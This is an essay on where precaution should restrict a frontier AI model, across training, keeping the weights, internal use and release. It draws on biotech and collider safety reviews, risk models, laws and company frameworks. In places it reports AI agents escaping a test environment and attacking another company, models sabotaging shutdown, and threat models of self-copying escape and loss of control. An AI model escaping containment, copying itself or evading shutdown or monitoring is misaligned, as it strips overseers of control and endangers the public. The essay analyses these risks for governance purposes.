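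The Cartagena Protocol to the Convention on Biological Diversity (2000) draws a similar boundary in international trade. The importing country must be notified before the first shipment of a living modified organism intended for release into its environment. It then has 270 days to decide, and its silence doesn't count as consent. It may refuse even if scientists are uncertain about the harm. Shipments for contained use are exempt from this procedure if the work will meet the importing country's standards, although that country can still require a risk assessment. The protocol's general duty to prevent or reduce risks also covers the development of these organisms, including contained work.

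This division works partly because inspectors can check the containment. The Irish EPA's *Contained use of GMOs* describes containment in terms of physical barriers between the organism and the environment. Biologists also usually know a lot about the organism they start from, so they can choose a class before the modified version exists. Probably the most important reason is that most of these organisms would do little damage if they got out, and a rule that relies on containment can tolerate a few leaks if no single leak is a disaster.

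### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

One leak could be a disaster if scientists have made a virus more contagious. In October 2014 the U.S. government stopped new federal funding for projects that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible between them through the respiratory route (U.S. Government, 2014). It referred to recent biosafety incidents in the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research* also mentions that altered pathogens could escape from laboratories.

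Scientists could still study the natural viruses, unless they expected the tests to make them more dangerous. The pause therefore restricted creating new hazards but left most laboratory work on existing ones alone. Officials planned to replace it within a year, but they did not issue guidance on reviewing such research until 2017. A broader policy followed in 2024, combining that guidance with older rules on research that others could misuse.

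The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. A day earlier, President Trump signed the executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), which called for a replacement policy within 120 days and a suspension of dangerous federally funded work in the meantime. The administration missed the deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for the National Institutes of Health, told Reason (2025) there was no practical reason for the delay.

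The replacement arrived on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the consequences for society could be serious. The outcomes include making an agent more transmissible, making it resistant to treatment, and reviving an extinct agent. If a project unexpectedly meets this definition, the scientists must stop immediately and notify the funding agency within 24 hours.

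Work that only might lead to one of these outcomes needs review by an independent board. The policy's definition of potential resembles the plausible-mechanism formula. Experts must expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", so an outcome that is technically possible but highly unlikely doesn't count.

Under this American policy, better containment doesn't make prohibited research permissible. Researchers whose work needs review have to submit a risk mitigation plan, but the plan is meant to ensure that nobody does the prohibited research, not to make that research safer. European officials, by contrast, can approve class 4 work if the containment is strong enough. A footnote softens the American ban, though, by calling for the benefits of developing medical countermeasures to be weighed against the possible harm.

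Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology objected to the ban in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, saying that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a prohibition on research that helps to detect and treat disease. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some people who favour tighter regulation fear the wording is too vague. Segal's objection is close to the argument for letting Larkfield continue reinforcement learning in a better sandbox. It is persuasive if better facilities would make an escape rare enough, which the people who wrote the policy evidently doubted.

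The 2025 suspension continues until agencies have issued their guidance and set up the new reviews. The policy's deadlines for guidance are 120 and 180 days, and the later one falls in January 2027.

The policy has two gaps relevant to AI. It applies mainly to federally funded research, and officials are still exploring what to do about private work. A similar rule for AI would barely affect companies that pay for their own training runs. The policy also permits purely computational work, including the design of new biological agents, unless it involves foreign entities of concern. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the policy alludes to the risks of AI without banning its use in hazardous biology.

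That permission makes some sense for a virus, because someone still has to build it from the design in a laboratory. A trained AI model requires no such step, because its weights are already the working model.

### Colliders and the experiment with no later gate

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory, some people feared that its collisions could destroy the Earth. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues examined three possibilities. A collision might create a black hole that absorbed ordinary matter, shift empty space into a lower-energy state that spread at the speed of light, or produce a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that converts other matter into more of itself.

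Physicists could not make a strangelet, examine it and then decide whether to release it, so the reviewers needed an argument that the collisions were safe before anyone produced them. Much of that argument came from cosmic rays, which have been causing similar collisions for billions of years. Physicists had estimated that about 10^47 comparable collisions had occurred in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us, compared with 2 × 10^11 planned at Brookhaven. Since none of the natural collisions had destroyed space, the reviewers put the chance that the collider would do so below 2 × 10^−36. For strangelets, they pointed out that the Moon has survived some 10^28 collisions between iron nuclei.

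Critics could reject the Moon argument by assuming that dangerous strangelets come only from collisions between gold nuclei, which are much rarer in cosmic rays. Jaffe and colleagues thought this unlikely and relied mainly on established physics. They explicitly declined to set an acceptable probability of disaster or to weigh probability against severity. That is reasonable if the argument is conclusive, but it doesn't help officials when an argument is good but not conclusive.

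CERN commissioned a similar review for its Large Hadron Collider. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated that cosmic rays had already produced collisions on Earth equivalent to about 100,000 of the collider's planned research programmes.

The comparison with cosmic rays is imperfect because a particle created by a cosmic ray would usually be moving so fast that it might fly straight through the Earth, while one created in a collider could be slow enough to stay. Physicists addressed this problem at length. They replied that electrically charged black holes would stop inside the Earth anyway, and that neutral ones would stop inside white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are far denser. Dangerous black holes would have destroyed those stars long ago, yet astronomers still see such stars. The review concluded that there was no basis for concern.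 Four of its five authors worked at CERN, which is a reason to want outside checks, though other physicists could examine every step of the reasoning.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, made a more general criticism. A report that gives a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe really gives that chance on the assumption that its own argument is sound. The full probability is

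P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe | sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe | flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The total chance of catastrophe would be just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Studies of retracted papers suggest that the chance of a serious flaw may be higher than one in a thousand.

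This is a serious problem for the very small risk estimates in AI safety cases. Suppose Larkfield argues that Heron has a one-in-ten-million chance of causing a catastrophe, but there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the risk would be one in a thousand. The overall risk is then about one in 100,000. A second, fully independent argument of the same quality would lower it to about one in five million, because the higher risk would apply only if both arguments were flawed. Larkfield would struggle to find such an argument, since most arguments about Heron would rely on the same tests.

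### When precaution moves to the earlier stage

No regulator states a common test, but one test explains most of the differences between these fields. Precaution applies to making something, and not just to releasing it, when containment can fail, the thing can copy itself or be copied, and nobody can reverse the failure.

| Case | Containment | Copying | Reversal | Where precaution acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
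| Low-risk modified microbe | Can fail, usually with little harm | Reproduces | Often difficult | Mainly at release |
| Enhanced pathogen | One escape may be enough | Spreads from person to person | Perhaps impossible | At creation |
| Feared collider products | None would work | Strangelets convert matter; altered space expands | Impossible | Before the experiment |
| Trained weights | Depends on security and sandboxes | Easy to copy, but need chips to run | Nobody can recall unknown copies | Disputed |

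The test needs some care, because every form of containment can fail. European researchers may create modified plants even though the seeds can also blow over a fence, reproduce and be impossible to retrieve. The answer changes when there is a credible chance that a single failure would be catastrophic. Officials can learn from a leak of ordinary microbes and improve the laboratory, but doing so after a pandemic starts is too late to prevent it.

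### Where trained weights fit

Weights are most like modified microbes in that developers can handle them under different levels of containment. Heron can answer questions in isolation, just as a factory can grow a useful microbe in a tank without releasing it.

Classification is harder for AI because a biologist starts with a known organism, while Larkfield knows only Heron's predecessors. Under the European rule about doubt, Larkfield could still train Heron, but it would have to start with strict containment and relax it only after tests showed that Heron was weaker than feared.

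Model weights most resemble a pathogen when they are stolen, since one copy is enough to make any number of others. But a virus can infect people without anyone intending it. If an employee left a drive containing Heron on a train, nothing would happen until someone found it and ran the model. This gives weights an extra margin of safety, although it doesn't protect anyone from a thief who intends to use them. The margin would disappear if a model could copy itself onto other computers and keep running there, and the escapes during testing in 2026 are a reason to check for that ability early. A training run with a substantial risk of producing such a model would most closely resemble the research that the US government now refuses to fund.

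Colliders are a poor analogy for pretraining, which Larkfield can safely interrupt. They are a better analogy for reinforcement learning if one escape could be catastrophic, because the safety argument must then come before the run. Larkfield's argument would be much weaker than the physicists'. Cosmic rays have already caused collisions more energetic than any a collider produces, many times and without catastrophe, whereas every model that developers have trained safely was less capable than the next one they want to build.

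Larkfield could try to compensate by increasing Heron's abilities gradually. The CERN reviewers also planned an early check, since the first thousand collisions between heavy nuclei would be enough to begin testing the theory behind their strangelet argument. They could accept learning from those collisions because they already had strong independent reasons to think the collisions were safe. Larkfield would need comparable reasons before Heron's first hours with tools, and its record with weaker models would provide only some of them.

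## Applying each principle to each stage

None of these comparisons settles whether precaution should restrict Heron's training. The narrowed principles give more definite answers, but each relies on assumptions a regulator would have to defend.

### Maximin with three options

Suppose Larkfield can decline to train Heron, train it and keep it locked up, or train it and release it. Maximin compares only the worst outcomes of these options.

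| Option | Credible routes to catastrophe through Heron | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Do not train | None | Everyone forgoes Heron's benefits |
| Train and hold | Escape during training or testing; theft | Catastrophe |
| Train and release | Escape, theft, and misuse by outsiders | Catastrophe |

Under maximin, the best option is not to train Heron. The other two options tie, because one credible route to catastrophe counts as much as ten. A copy of Heron on a disconnected server therefore rates the same as a copy that anyone can download. Comparing the second-worst outcomes doesn't help much, since someone who stole the copy on the server could also do damage just short of a catastrophe.

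An official could fix this with a plausibility threshold, as Gardiner does when he counts only realistic outcomes. If no realistic theft or escape could lead to catastrophe, the worst case of holding Heron is that Larkfield wastes its money, and Gardiner's principle restricts only release. If either route is realistic, the worst case of holding is as bad as that of releasing. Theft probably passes the threshold more easily than escape, because the leading companies probably can't keep out a determined state, whereas the escapes of 2026 were far from catastrophic.

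The official could also rank the options by likelihood without estimating any probabilities. A released Heron could cause a catastrophe in nearly all the ways a locked-up Heron could, and in others too. Holding is therefore safer than releasing, whatever the exact probabilities. This reasoning is sensible, but it is no longer maximin, and the official still wouldn't know whether holding is safe enough.

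### The worst case of not training

The table may make abstaining look too safe. If Larkfield doesn't train Heron, a less careful company or a hostile government may train something similar, and then the worst case of abstaining is also a catastrophe.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) goes further, arguing that the size of the catastrophe may not deter anyone. In Tan's model, two players race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do any cognitive task a person can. The winner takes nearly everything, and a catastrophe harms both players equally.

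In a simplified example, suppose the first player to deploy gains 100, the other gains nothing, and the deployment has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe in which each player loses 10,000. Deploying first has an expected value of 100 − 1,000 = −900, and letting the rival deploy first has an expected value of −1,000. Both are losses, but deploying first is better by 100, and would be even if each player stood to lose a million. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which players deploy despite an expected loss, and finds that this region widens as the catastrophe gets worse.

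The loss from a catastrophe cancels out only if the chance of catastrophe is the same whoever goes first. If that chance were 12% with Larkfield first and 10% with its rival first, going first would be worth −1,100 to Larkfield, and it should wait. Tan also assumes the race is already under way. In an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which Tan discusses, players can still choose whether to race, and a large enough danger makes mutual restraint stable. Tan's players are choosing when to deploy, so the argument undermines the case for restricting release at least as much as the case for restricting training.

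In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reply to people who think their country should race to build AGI. They first present that view as a game between two countries. Each country gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced than if both did.

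They think these payoffs are wrong. Racing makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely, including a takeover by AI with unintended aims and a preventive war by a country afraid of losing. A country that wins may also not gain control over the others. They accept that racing might be warranted against an opponent certain to race, but find that certainty implausible, partly because racing gives the opponent a reason to race too. They recommend cooperation and perhaps some deterrence.

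This is a good reply for governments, which can negotiate. It is weaker for Larkfield, whose competitors are already training models and won't stop just because Larkfield does. It also doesn't help pure maximin, under which a rival training first need only be a credible possibility to matter. If that possibility counts, all three options have a catastrophic worst case, and maximin no longer gives any reason to prefer not training.

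The worst case of not training might be terrible even if every country abstained. Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that about 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might prevent many of the causes, such as disease and ageing. His simplest calculation assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left and that a successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400. Launching it immediately would then increase their life expectancy unless it had more than about a 97% chance of killing everyone (1 − 40/1,400 = 0.97).

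The calculation counts only people who are alive now, so it leaves out the future generations that extinction would prevent. It also concerns superintelligence, which forgoing one model like Heron would delay only slightly, if at all. Even on Bostrom's assumptions, maximin would favour abstaining, because the worst outcome of building a superintelligence is that everyone dies soon, while the worst outcome of abstaining is presumably that they die later. His argument amounts to an objection to using maximin when the possible gains are so large.

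### Irreversible harm

In *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, Sunstein (2018) describes his principle for irreversible harm as paying a premium to freeze the status quo and stay flexible while new information arrives. In January Heron does not yet exist, so freezing the status quo means not training it. But Larkfield can get much of the information it needs only by training and testing Heron.

Bostrom gives a reason to think this information would be valuable. Before AGI exists, safety researchers must work with weaker systems and guess which results will carry over. Once they have AGI, they can run it in a closed environment, probe it, and perhaps use it to help with the research. He expects a few weeks or months of very rapid progress on safety, followed by about a year of fast progress. In many of his scenarios, the best course is to reach AGI quickly and then pause before deploying it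 fully.

Bostrom's model places most of the danger from a new system at its launch, so he assumes that a system that has been built but not launched is fairly safe. Someone who worries about theft or escape will find his advice less convincing. The tests he models are also weak. A system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe still passes four times out of five, so a pass doesn't reliably distinguish it from one with a 10% chance. Bostrom adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

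But training Heron also removes the option of not having it, at least once a copy leaves the company. The irreversibility principle should therefore allow the training if Larkfield can protect the weights and would delete them after a bad test result. Once further tests would reveal little, learning from them is no longer a reason to keep Heron.

Under this principle, the case for restriction is clearest for publishing the weights, because nobody can recall them and Larkfield can learn more by waiting. A hosted release is harder to judge, because Larkfield can withdraw the model, but rivals will keep what they have learned from its answers.

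### Principles that require a mechanism

Hartzell-Nichols's principle requires a well-understood mechanism, so it would restrict release and require good security to keep Heron away from criminals. It would restrict training and internal use much less, because the main danger at those stages is loss of control, whose mechanism is less well understood.

This result is uncomfortable because the principle is least restrictive where our understanding is poorest. Its supporters could reply that, without this requirement, anyone could block a project by imagining a disaster.

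The looser formula, which requires only a plausible mechanism, also covers loss of control. The Hugging Face breach made the first part of that mechanism much more plausible, because agents escaped their test environment and attacked another company. The later steps are still conjecture. An official using this formula would probably let Larkfield pretrain Heron with good security, but require strong containment before Larkfield gives it tools.

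### Weighing what each restriction adds

The weaker form of Sunstein's catastrophe principle compares expected losses, so the case for a restriction depends on how much risk it removes beyond what the other restrictions already remove. A ban on training adds only a little protection if Larkfield has excellent security and no intention of releasing Heron, but it removes most of the risk if Larkfield's later restrictions would all fail under commercial pressure. The principle can therefore allow one company to train a model and forbid another from training the same one.

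To make this comparison, an official needs to know whether the danger comes from creating a stronger model or from its continued existence. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* credits this distinction to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A state risk grows with the time spent in a condition. For example, an asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from moving to a new condition and doesn't generally depend on how long the move takes.

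The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, builds a model of frontier AI around these two hazards. State hazard comes from having the current model around, and it builds up month by month. Step hazard comes from training a more capable model that nobody understands yet, and it builds up with each gain in capability. In the model,

monthly hazard = (state hazard + step hazard per unit of capability × speed of progress) × e^(−safety knowledge).

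The last term means that safety research reduces both hazards by the same proportion.

Suppose having Heron carries a risk of 0.1% a month, and moving from Heron to its successor Egret carries a risk of 1%. If Larkfield takes six months to make the move, the total risk is about 0.6% + 1% = 1.6%. If it takes twelve months, the total is about 1.2% + 1% = 2.2%. Slowing down adds six months of state hazard and leaves the step hazard unchanged. A pause in training avoids the step hazard only until training resumes, and the state hazard continues in the meantime.

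Delay therefore helps only if people use the time to reduce risk. In this example, the extra six months reduce the total risk only if researchers learn enough to cut the step hazard by more than 60%, or by somewhat less if they also make Heron safer.

Step hazard applies mainly to training, and state hazard applies mainly to keeping and using a model. This match is only approximate, because Gan's state hazard depends on a model's capability and on safety knowledge, but not on who has access. In one policy Gan studies, the company serves no customers for 30 months, and this doesn't lower the state hazard. Gan's model can help an official decide how fast training should go, but not whether to restrict internal use or release.

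### Gan's scenario

Gan uses the AI Futures Project's judgements to choose numbers for the model. The scenario starts when an AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when one outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. At full speed, the scenario lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan assumes that state and step hazard contribute equally.

A regulator then promises that development will run no more than 12 months late, because a foreign rival would otherwise catch up, and that the hazard will never exceed 0.0492 a month (about 1.6% for each of three companies). Without any safety research, the state hazard of the final model alone would be about 57 times this ceiling, so researchers would have to halve the hazard nearly six times. If the company devoted all its computing power to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, for a total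 of 17.2 months.

The regulator has 30 months, but nobody knows how productive safety research will be. If it is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes (17.2/30), no policy can keep both promises. At 69% or more, a policy can certainly keep both by having the company spend a year on safety research alone and then follow its original development path a year late. By then, chips are plentiful enough that capability research needs an eighth of the company's computing power instead of half, leaving the rest for safety. Between 57% and 69%, Gan's results don't show whether any policy would work.

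| Policy | Productivity of safety research | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | As assumed | 75% chance of catastrophe |
| A 12-month pause at the start, with research computing power moved to safety | As assumed | 15% chance of catastrophe |
| A year of safety research, then development with all spare computing power on safety | 69% of the assumed level | 8% chance of catastrophe; customers lose 13% of five years' services |
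| A permanent cut in capability research, with no pause | Zero | 5.4 percentage points more risk than full speed |

The timing of a pause matters because, at full speed, three quarters of the hazard falls in the last three months. If safety research continues at its usual share of computing power, a short pause after about month 16 increases the total risk. By then the existing model is dangerous to keep, and little development remains that new safety knowledge could make safer. This counts against plans to train up to a dangerous model and pause only then.

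These figures show what certain judgements imply, and aren't estimates. Gan notes that a forecasting group put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and that surveys of researchers give medians of 5% to 10%. The model also assumes that companies obey, that somebody can measure the hazard, and that the danger ends with the 18-month period (or its delayed version). The productivity of safety research is perhaps the weakest input, since nobody has measured it in these terms.

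*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper, examines why companies would go at full speed. In its calculations, three racing companies finish in 18 months, while a common rule serving their joint interests would extend this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. One company slowing down alone achieves much less, because its rivals slow down only partly. The size of these effects depends heavily on the inputs, but the results suggest that a limit on the pace of training should cover every company.

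In the companion paper's model, if every company immediately published its findings about capabilities, none could get ahead and all would slow to the coordinated pace. Gan cautions that real releases come late, leave some research private and help foreign rivals. The catastrophe in the model is a loss of control, so the result doesn't address the main objection to publishing Heron's weights, which is that someone might misuse them.

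### A risk budget for Heron

A monthly ceiling protects people less than it appears to. If the hazard stayed at Gan's ceiling for all 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be about 77%. The chance is much lower under Gan's policies only because they keep the hazard well below the ceiling most of the time. A limit on total risk would address this directly.

Suppose an official lets Larkfield impose a total risk of 0.5% over the time it expects to keep Heron. These chances of catastrophe are invented:

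- Training and testing carry a risk of 0.05%.
- There is a 4% chance that someone steals the weights, and a 5% chance that a theft leads to catastrophe, which makes 0.2%.
- Internal use carries a risk of 0.3%.
- Open-weight release carries a risk of 2%.

| Course of action | Calculation | Total risk | Under the 0.5% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train, test and hold | 0.05 + 0.2 | 0.25% | Yes |
| Also use internally | 0.05 + 0.2 + 0.3 | 0.55% | No |
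| Use internally, with half the theft risk | 0.05 + 0.1 + 0.3 | 0.45% | Yes |
| Use internally and publish the weights | 0.05 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 2 | 2.55% | No |
| Train, with a 30% chance of going on to both | 0.25 + 0.3 × (0.3 + 2) | 0.94% | No |

Adding the chances is accurate enough when they are this small. If the risks are independent, the exact figure for doing everything is 2.54%.

Halving the risk of theft makes internal use acceptable, even though security doesn't make internal use itself safer. An official who judged each stage separately would miss this tradeoff. But the margin is small. If the 0.3% covers a year of internal use, each further month adds 0.025%. Two more months would then take Larkfield from 0.45% to the limit, even if the risk of theft stopped growing. The risk from training and testing is more like a step hazard, which Larkfield incurs once.

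The last row applies the actualist view that a developer's likely later conduct counts. Larkfield may intend only to train and hold Heron, but if there is a 30% chance that it will go on to internal use and open release, the decision to train carries a risk of 0.94%. Halving the theft risk through better security only lowers this to 0.84%. The decision to train passes only if the chance of those later steps is below about 11%. Larkfield would therefore gain more from committing credibly to stop after training, perhaps by giving an outside custodian a veto over open release.

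An official who weighs benefits might decide differently from one who follows the budget. If a catastrophe means ten million deaths, a 0.25% risk amounts to 25,000 expected deaths. If Heron is trained but not used, it produces information but no cures or code, which may not be enough to justify that loss. Internal use adds 30,000 expected deaths but also brings most of the early benefits. The official who weighs benefits could therefore sensibly reject "train and hold" and accept "train and use", while the budget allows only "train and hold" unless Larkfield improves its security.

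The same official would also count any catastrophe that Heron helps prevent. If Larkfield used Heron to fix software flaws, and this reduced the danger from rivals' models by 0.3 percentage points, internal use would add no risk overall. Larkfield has an interest in claiming such a reduction, so the official should want good evidence for it.

### Verdicts for each principle and stage

The grid below assumes that Heron is more capable than any model the public can download, and that it could contribute to a catastrophe in the wrong hands. "Conditional" means that Larkfield may go ahead only if the statement after it is true. After "forbidden" or "allowed", the statement is the assumption behind the verdict.

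| Principle | Training and testing | Keeping the weights | Internal use | Hosted release | Open-weight release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure maximin | Forbidden: a catastrophic escape is possible, and abstaining has a milder worst case | Forbidden: a catastrophic theft is possible, and deletion would prevent it | Forbidden: a catastrophic loss of control is possible | Forbidden: catastrophic misuse is possible | Forbidden: catastrophic misuse is possible |
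| Gardiner's core principle | Conditional: containment makes a catastrophic escape unrealistic | Conditional: security makes a catastrophic theft unrealistic | Conditional: staff could realistically shut Heron down | Conditional: safeguards make catastrophic misuse unrealistic | Forbidden: catastrophic misuse is realistic, and the gains matter less |
| Catastrophic Harm (stronger form) and Anti-Catastrophe | Conditional: containment removes the worst case at a lower cost than a ban | Conditional: security removes the worst case | Conditional: limits on access remove the worst case | Conditional: Larkfield could withdraw Heron in time | Forbidden: no later measure removes the worst case |
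| Catastrophic Harm, weaker form | Conditional: Larkfield will use Heron enough to justify the risk | Conditional: Larkfield buys any security worth more than it costs | Allowed: the benefits exceed the expected loss | Allowed: the benefits exceed the expected loss | Forbidden: a 2% risk outweighs the benefits |
| Irreversible Harm | Conditional: Larkfield can delete every copy and would do so | Conditional: tests still have something to teach | Conditional: staff can trace and undo Heron's work | Conditional: rivals would learn little before a withdrawal | Forbidden: nobody can recall the weights, and waiting brings information |
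| Hartzell-Nichols's principle | Allowed: we don't understand well how an escape would become a catastrophe | Conditional: security blocks a thief's well-understood route to a weapon | Allowed: we don't understand well how a loss of control would become a catastrophe | Conditional: safeguards block the well-understood kinds of misuse | Forbidden: users can remove those safeguards |
| Plausible mechanism | Conditional: containment is in place before Heron gets tools | Conditional: security blocks the plausible thieves | Conditional: Heron can't change its own monitoring | Conditional: Larkfield can detect and stop dangerous use | Forbidden: misuse is plausible and Larkfield couldn't stop it |

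## Where laws, company policies and proposals place the restriction

Most of the narrowed principles would let Larkfield train, store and use Heron on certain conditions. Somebody has to set those conditions and stop the company if it doesn't meet them. The main laws on frontier models in Europe, California and New York don't let an official refuse permission for a training run. Some company policies can stop a run, but the companies can change them.

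### Laws that start from training but mostly restrict release

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model reaches that figure or the developer learns that it will. But the developer's duties depend on placing the model on the European market, and the Act exempts research, testing and development before that point.

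Larkfield's obligations therefore depend heavily on what it plans to do with Heron. The Commission dates a model's lifecycle from the start of pretraining, so if Larkfield plans to sell Heron in Europe, it has to consider the model's risks from January. If it plans to keep Heron for its own researchers, it may have almost no obligations to the Commission, even though the model is just as dangerous.

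Developers can show that they comply with the Act by signing a voluntary Code of Practice. Signatories run light tests at set points during development and do a full assessment before putting a model on the market. They also promise to continue developing, selling or using a model only if its systemic risk is acceptable, which could mean stopping a training run. The Commission's strongest powers concern release, since it can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

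OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which summarises how the company meets the Code, is vaguer about training. OpenAI won't deploy a model with unacceptable remaining risk without further safeguards, but may approve "continued development and internal use" if the risk is acceptable. The framework doesn't specify what happens to a training run when the risk is too high.

California's SB 53 has a higher threshold of 10^26 operations, but it covers any company that has begun training a model above that threshold, whether or not the company plans to sell it. Larkfield would therefore have duties from January, mostly to disclose information. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including how it reviews that risk before using a model extensively in-house. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow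 its own framework.

SB 53 could make a company's voluntary promise to halt training enforceable if the company puts the promise in the framework that the law requires. OpenAI has designated its *Frontier Governance Framework* for this purpose. Its promise to halt development is in a separate document, the *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI says goes beyond the law in places. California therefore probably couldn't fine OpenAI for breaking that promise.

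New York's amended RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, drops the 2025 version's ban on deploying unreasonably risky models. It largely follows California in requiring companies to publish and report, and it doesn't let officials stop a training run.

### Bills before Congress

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach. The bill covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power. It would require their developers to be able to stop a system running, cut off its users and shut it down. Developers would also have 15 days to report a "covered incident", such as a model sabotaging a shutdown instruction or causing at least ten deaths through unintended conduct. After such an incident,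 the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response, and a company that disobeyed could face fines of up to $20 million a day.

Under the bill, an incident doesn't count if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a structured test, so the bill might not have applied to them. Yet the sponsors' announcement, Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), lists the breach as one of two problems the bill addresses. The draft's timing may explain this. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026) notes that the draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

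A government lawyer could argue that the exception didn't apply. The bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and agents running commands on another company's servers have presumably left that environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI would have a decent reply. Its reply would be weaker for the escape in late May, which happened during training.

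A second obstacle would apply to both cases. The bill covers only companies that operate a covered system, make "such technology" available to outsiders and earn at least $500 million a year from it. If "such technology" means the particular model, a developer could keep its most dangerous model outside the bill by never selling it.

The bill's powers also fit a running model better than a training run. An order to stop inference (running a model to produce outputs) would interrupt reinforcement learning, because Heron has to act before the software can score it, but wouldn't obviously interrupt pretraining. The Secretary could order other measures, but the company would have to preserve the weights, presumably so that investigators could study them. Thieves could still steal a model shut down this way.

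Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have proposed a broader law, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which provides for federal oversight of both development and deployment. It would require independent audits and transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Officials could learn much more about Heron's training from audits, but they would also need the power to act on anything alarming they found.

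Anthropic has been circulating its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. The Next Web reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that, under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That is almost the reverse of precaution, because officials would have to prove the danger before they could act. It would also make early intervention very difficult, since in January, for example, nobody could show that Heron posed any imminent risk.

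Anthropic's chief executive went further the next month in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, but proposes "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without people. Such a limit would restrict training and internal use together, which makes sense when Heron is helping to build Egret. Larkfield could still train Egret, but more slowly.

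### What "Critical" requires at OpenAI

The clearest written commitment to stop a training run is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). It covers three kinds of capability (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets two levels of danger for each. A model that reaches the High level needs appropriate security during development and adequate safeguards before deployment. A model that reaches High in cybersecurity also needs safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use.

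At the Critical level, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The promise applies whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

OpenAI first had to apply this in August 2026, to Astra. On 7 August it announced that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) says that the company paused activities involving Astra that didn't meet new, stricter security controls, while those that did could continue. This restriction was narrower than a literal reading of "halt further development" would suggest, because it applied only to development that OpenAI considered inadequately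 protected.

Eleven days later, a significant amount of Astra work was still on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI had also begun monitoring every use of Astra with tools, which it estimated added about 20% to the computing needed for the monitored work. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the same day that the company was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework*.

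On 28 August OpenAI restarted a large reinforcement learning run for future versions of Astra. Four days later it published *Path to Astra* (2026), which gave the formal Critical rating and OpenAI's judgement that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. GPT-6 Astra went on sale on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning.

OpenAI seems to have fulfilled the purpose of its promise in a reasonable way. The 2025 framework doesn't say what a Critical standard would be, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. Instead, it set new requirements in August, while it was still rewriting the framework, and applied them before restarting the large run. But OpenAI both wrote the missing standard and decided that it had met it. Under the framework, an internal advisory group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership can reject them,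 and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

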